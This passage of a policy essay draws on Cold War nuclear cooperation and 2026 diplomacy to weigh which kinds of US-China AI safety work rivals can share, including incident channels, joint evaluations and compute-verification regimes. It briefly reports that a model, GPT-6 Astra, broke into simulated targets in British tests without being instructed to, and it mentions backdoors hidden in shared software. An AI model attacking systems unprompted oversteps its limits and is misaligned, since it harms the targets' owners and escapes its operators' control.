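| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Shared the basic idea of PALs | The device was simple |
| Russia, from the 1990s | Helped secure warheads and nuclear material | The technology was complex, but scientists had built close ties |
| China, 1990s | Withheld help with weapon safety | The technology was complex and ties were weak |
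| Pakistan, around 2000 | Withheld PALs, though it later paid for simpler security equipment | The technology was complex and ties were weak |

Four cases can't rule out other explanations. Russia in the 1990s was poor and fairly friendly, and Washington feared that someone would steal Russian warheads. China's earlier request for PALs also shows that law and politics can block help that would reveal little. Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) describes a visit to China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s by Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, whose hosts asked for help with PALs. US Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reading was doubtful, because the treaty's ban on assistance concerns countries without nuclear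 weapons. Agnew thought the refusal short-sighted. Describing the 1960s device would have revealed almost nothing that Moscow had not already heard.

### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped build its ties with China. Those ties began with visits by Chinese physicists in 1978, and from 1984 the two countries also worked together on tracking nuclear material. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues believed that China relied mainly on careful handling to keep its warheads safe. The warheads apparently lacked a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside goes off at a single point.

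Hecker wanted a broad programme of scientific exchange that might eventually lead to work on weapon safety. Washington approved a much narrower one on non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six government bodies supervised it, and the American scientists lost much of their direct contact with Chinese weapon designers. The programme's main achievement was a June 1998 demonstration in Beijing of how to guard and account for nuclear material.

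Later that year, the congressional committee investigating Loral and Hughes over their help with Chinese rockets widened its inquiry to include espionage at the weapons laboratories. An informant had given the CIA evidence in 1995 that China had details of the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead. In its findings, known as the Cox Report, the committee accused China of stealing designs for the most advanced American warheads. After the report, US agencies and Congress discouraged contact with Chinese scientists, and China cut off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

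A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying and had probably used them to speed up its weapons work. But the panel also said that laboratory contacts could help with weapon safety, and it asked for a separate assessment of the value of those contacts. Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

Attempts to restart the exchanges failed over the wording of a letter. The Chinese general in charge of weapons research wanted Washington to state that the earlier cooperation had been "legal" and "mutually beneficial", but Bush administration officials would accept only "legal". The Cox Report had embarrassed Chinese weapons scientists too, because many people in China believed the scientists had copied American work.

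Civilian cooperation recovered better than cooperation between the weapons laboratories. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped to protect radioactive material at 11 Chinese facilities. Official work on nuclear security has since stalled again, according to NTI, an American non-profit that held a meeting of experts from both countries near Beijing in July 2026. The weapons laboratories never resumed their programme, so the United States lost one of its few ways to learn about China's weapons complex. China's weapon scientists kept working with Russia's.

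Hecker has an interest in defending a programme he helped to create, but his account contains the best argument against it. He thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories trained people and organised research, and that China later rebuilt its own weapons laboratories along similar lines. An exchange can therefore strengthen a rival even if no secrets leak. A Chinese researcher who spent a year with an American developer's safety team would learn how the company plans and runs large experiments, even without access to the model's weights.

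### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks for a government that works with a rival on AI safety:

- The research might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It might help the rival more than it helps the government's own side.
- It might expose secrets, including some that have nothing to do with AI.
- It might give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

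They use these risks to compare four areas of work.

| Area | Raises capability everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols (agreed procedures and good practice) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification (ways to check claims about a model or data centre) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
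| Evaluations (tests of models) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Experts judged protocols and verification to be easier areas for rivals to cooperate on than evaluations and infrastructure, though they didn't rule out either of the harder two. Their ratings cover only risk, so a protocol could be safe to negotiate and still not change what developers do.

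A shared definition of an AI incident, with a standard form for reporting one, is an easy case for cooperation between rivals. Writing the form doesn't make any model more capable, and it gives neither side an advantage because it records what both already know. A completed form might contain secrets, so the two governments would have to agree which details to leave out. Neither side needs access to the other's systems, so there is little opportunity for sabotage. The main danger is that one side will push for a definition that covers the other's failures better than its own.

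A joint test of whether an unreleased model can break into a power company's network is much harder. The test would not directly improve the model, but it would give the rival methods for drawing out a model's abilities and a score that developers might train their models to raise. A realistic test would also expose the company's defences. The testers would need access to the model with its safeguards off, and a hostile government could use that access to plan attacks or look for weaknesses.

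The two governments could avoid most of these risks if each tested its own models and told the other only whether those models exceeded an agreed danger level, though each would then have to trust the other's report.

In Ding's terms, the incident form resembles an early PAL and the joint test resembles a later one. Many safety methods are easier to share than their complexity suggests, because a developer can publish a paper and a Chinese company can try the method on its own models without any contact between the two. Researchers already share a lot this way. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have co-written more papers with researchers in China than in any other foreign country, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors.

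The usefulness of safety knowledge to a Chinese developer depends on how it releases its models. A better method for refusing dangerous requests would help Moonshot on its hosted service but not in downloaded copies of Kimi K3, because users can remove it. Methods for controlling a system inside the laboratory would be more useful, since Moonshot could apply them before releasing a model.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

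Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September, U.S. and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls it the two countries' first, although the Biden administration had held one with China in Geneva in May 2024.

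The firmest commitments came at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, when each government published its own text. Both texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November, and for a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so neither commitment is limited to systems far more capable than people. The White House said that the leaders had agreed on this term, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

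Neither text defines an incident or says who will answer a message. A channel only works if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In British tests, GPT-6 Astra broke into simulated targets without being instructed to. If an American company's AI agent did the same to a Chinese hospital's network, American officials could promptly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. But they would have to admit the failure before they fully understood it, and Chinese officials would have to believe them.

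Other statements from these meetings are weaker evidence of what the governments will do. In China's account of the September talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*), but this was an offer rather than an agreement. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

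The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how it would work. Taking part could mean approving every strike or only switching the system on. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was much narrower but clearer, since it left the decision to use nuclear weapons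 with people.

The American rule on chips in overseas data centres took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, so Washington can evidently tighten restrictions and keep talking to Beijing. But the Cox Report led to the end of a more developed programme than this one, and in September, the same month as the summit, American agencies had accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Hecker already sees similarities between the Cox Report and a recent congressional report on Chinese access to Energy Department research.

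### An agreement that begins with the rivals

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can continue safely. The agreement would start with these two countries instead of a bloc of allies. People could keep using existing AI systems.

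The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the 2025 American rule on model weights, and monitor smaller runs down to 10^22. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so someone with a few unmonitored chips could not easily train a banned model. The coalition would also ban research into methods that would make these limits ineffective, such as much more efficient training.

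If the agreement worked, it would remove much of the reason to withhold safety research, because no country could use that research to win a race. But neither government would stop unless it could verify that the other had stopped too, and this verification is the main obstacle.

Inspectors would have to count chips and find out what the chips were doing. Counting is easier because few companies make chips and large data centres use too much electricity to hide easily, although the count would miss smuggled chips. Bucknall and colleagues say methods for checking what chips are doing are at an early stage, and the checking equipment would have to withstand physical tampering. An inspector might also learn how a data centre protects itself, and a government that helped design the equipment could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in the open and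 paying people to find flaws.

China may also distrust any check that relies on American chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in one of its chips. Nvidia denied that there were any.

The research ban would be even harder to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers could look for a more efficient training method. Scher and colleagues accept that such advances could weaken their agreement and that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

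Nuclear arms control had the same difficulty. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods, and in 1990 a treaty the two governments had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests came into force. Rivals can therefore work on verification before they agree to a limit. American and Chinese engineers could test ways of checking a data centre's activity now, even though neither government is ready to stop training larger models.

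### Whether allies should agree on methods first

The talks that led to the 1963 nuclear test ban began in Geneva in 1958, when scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met scientists from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania to work out how to detect tests. The Western countries were allied against the Soviet Union, but the two groups still recommended a common detection system.

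An allied group can make such talks easier. Ten governments that have compared their tests can offer China one tried method instead of ten competing ones. Chinese testers already have access to the guidance that the network of AI institutes published in July. Allies can also practise exchanging incident reports among themselves and find out which details they can safely leave out.

But a finished standard leaves outsiders little to negotiate. Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments and companies often use standards to promote their own interests, so Beijing would have reason to suspect rules written by its rivals. Separate systems are already forming. In 2024 a research institute under China's industry ministry published safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, while most leading Western developers signed a different set at a summit in Seoul. The longer companies build their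 procedures around separate commitments, the harder those procedures will be to change. The division would also deepen if allies sold chips only to buyers who accepted their methods, because China could then treat every safety proposal as part of the export controls.

Whether allies should begin alone depends on the work. They should do so on tests that use secret intelligence or unreleased models, since they could not show most of that material to China. Both sides need to work on incident definitions and verification methods from the start, because these are of little use between rivals unless both accept them. Scientists from rival countries can already work together on less sensitive subjects. For example, experts from 30 countries, including the United States and China, contributed to an international report on AI safety whose first version appeared in 2024.
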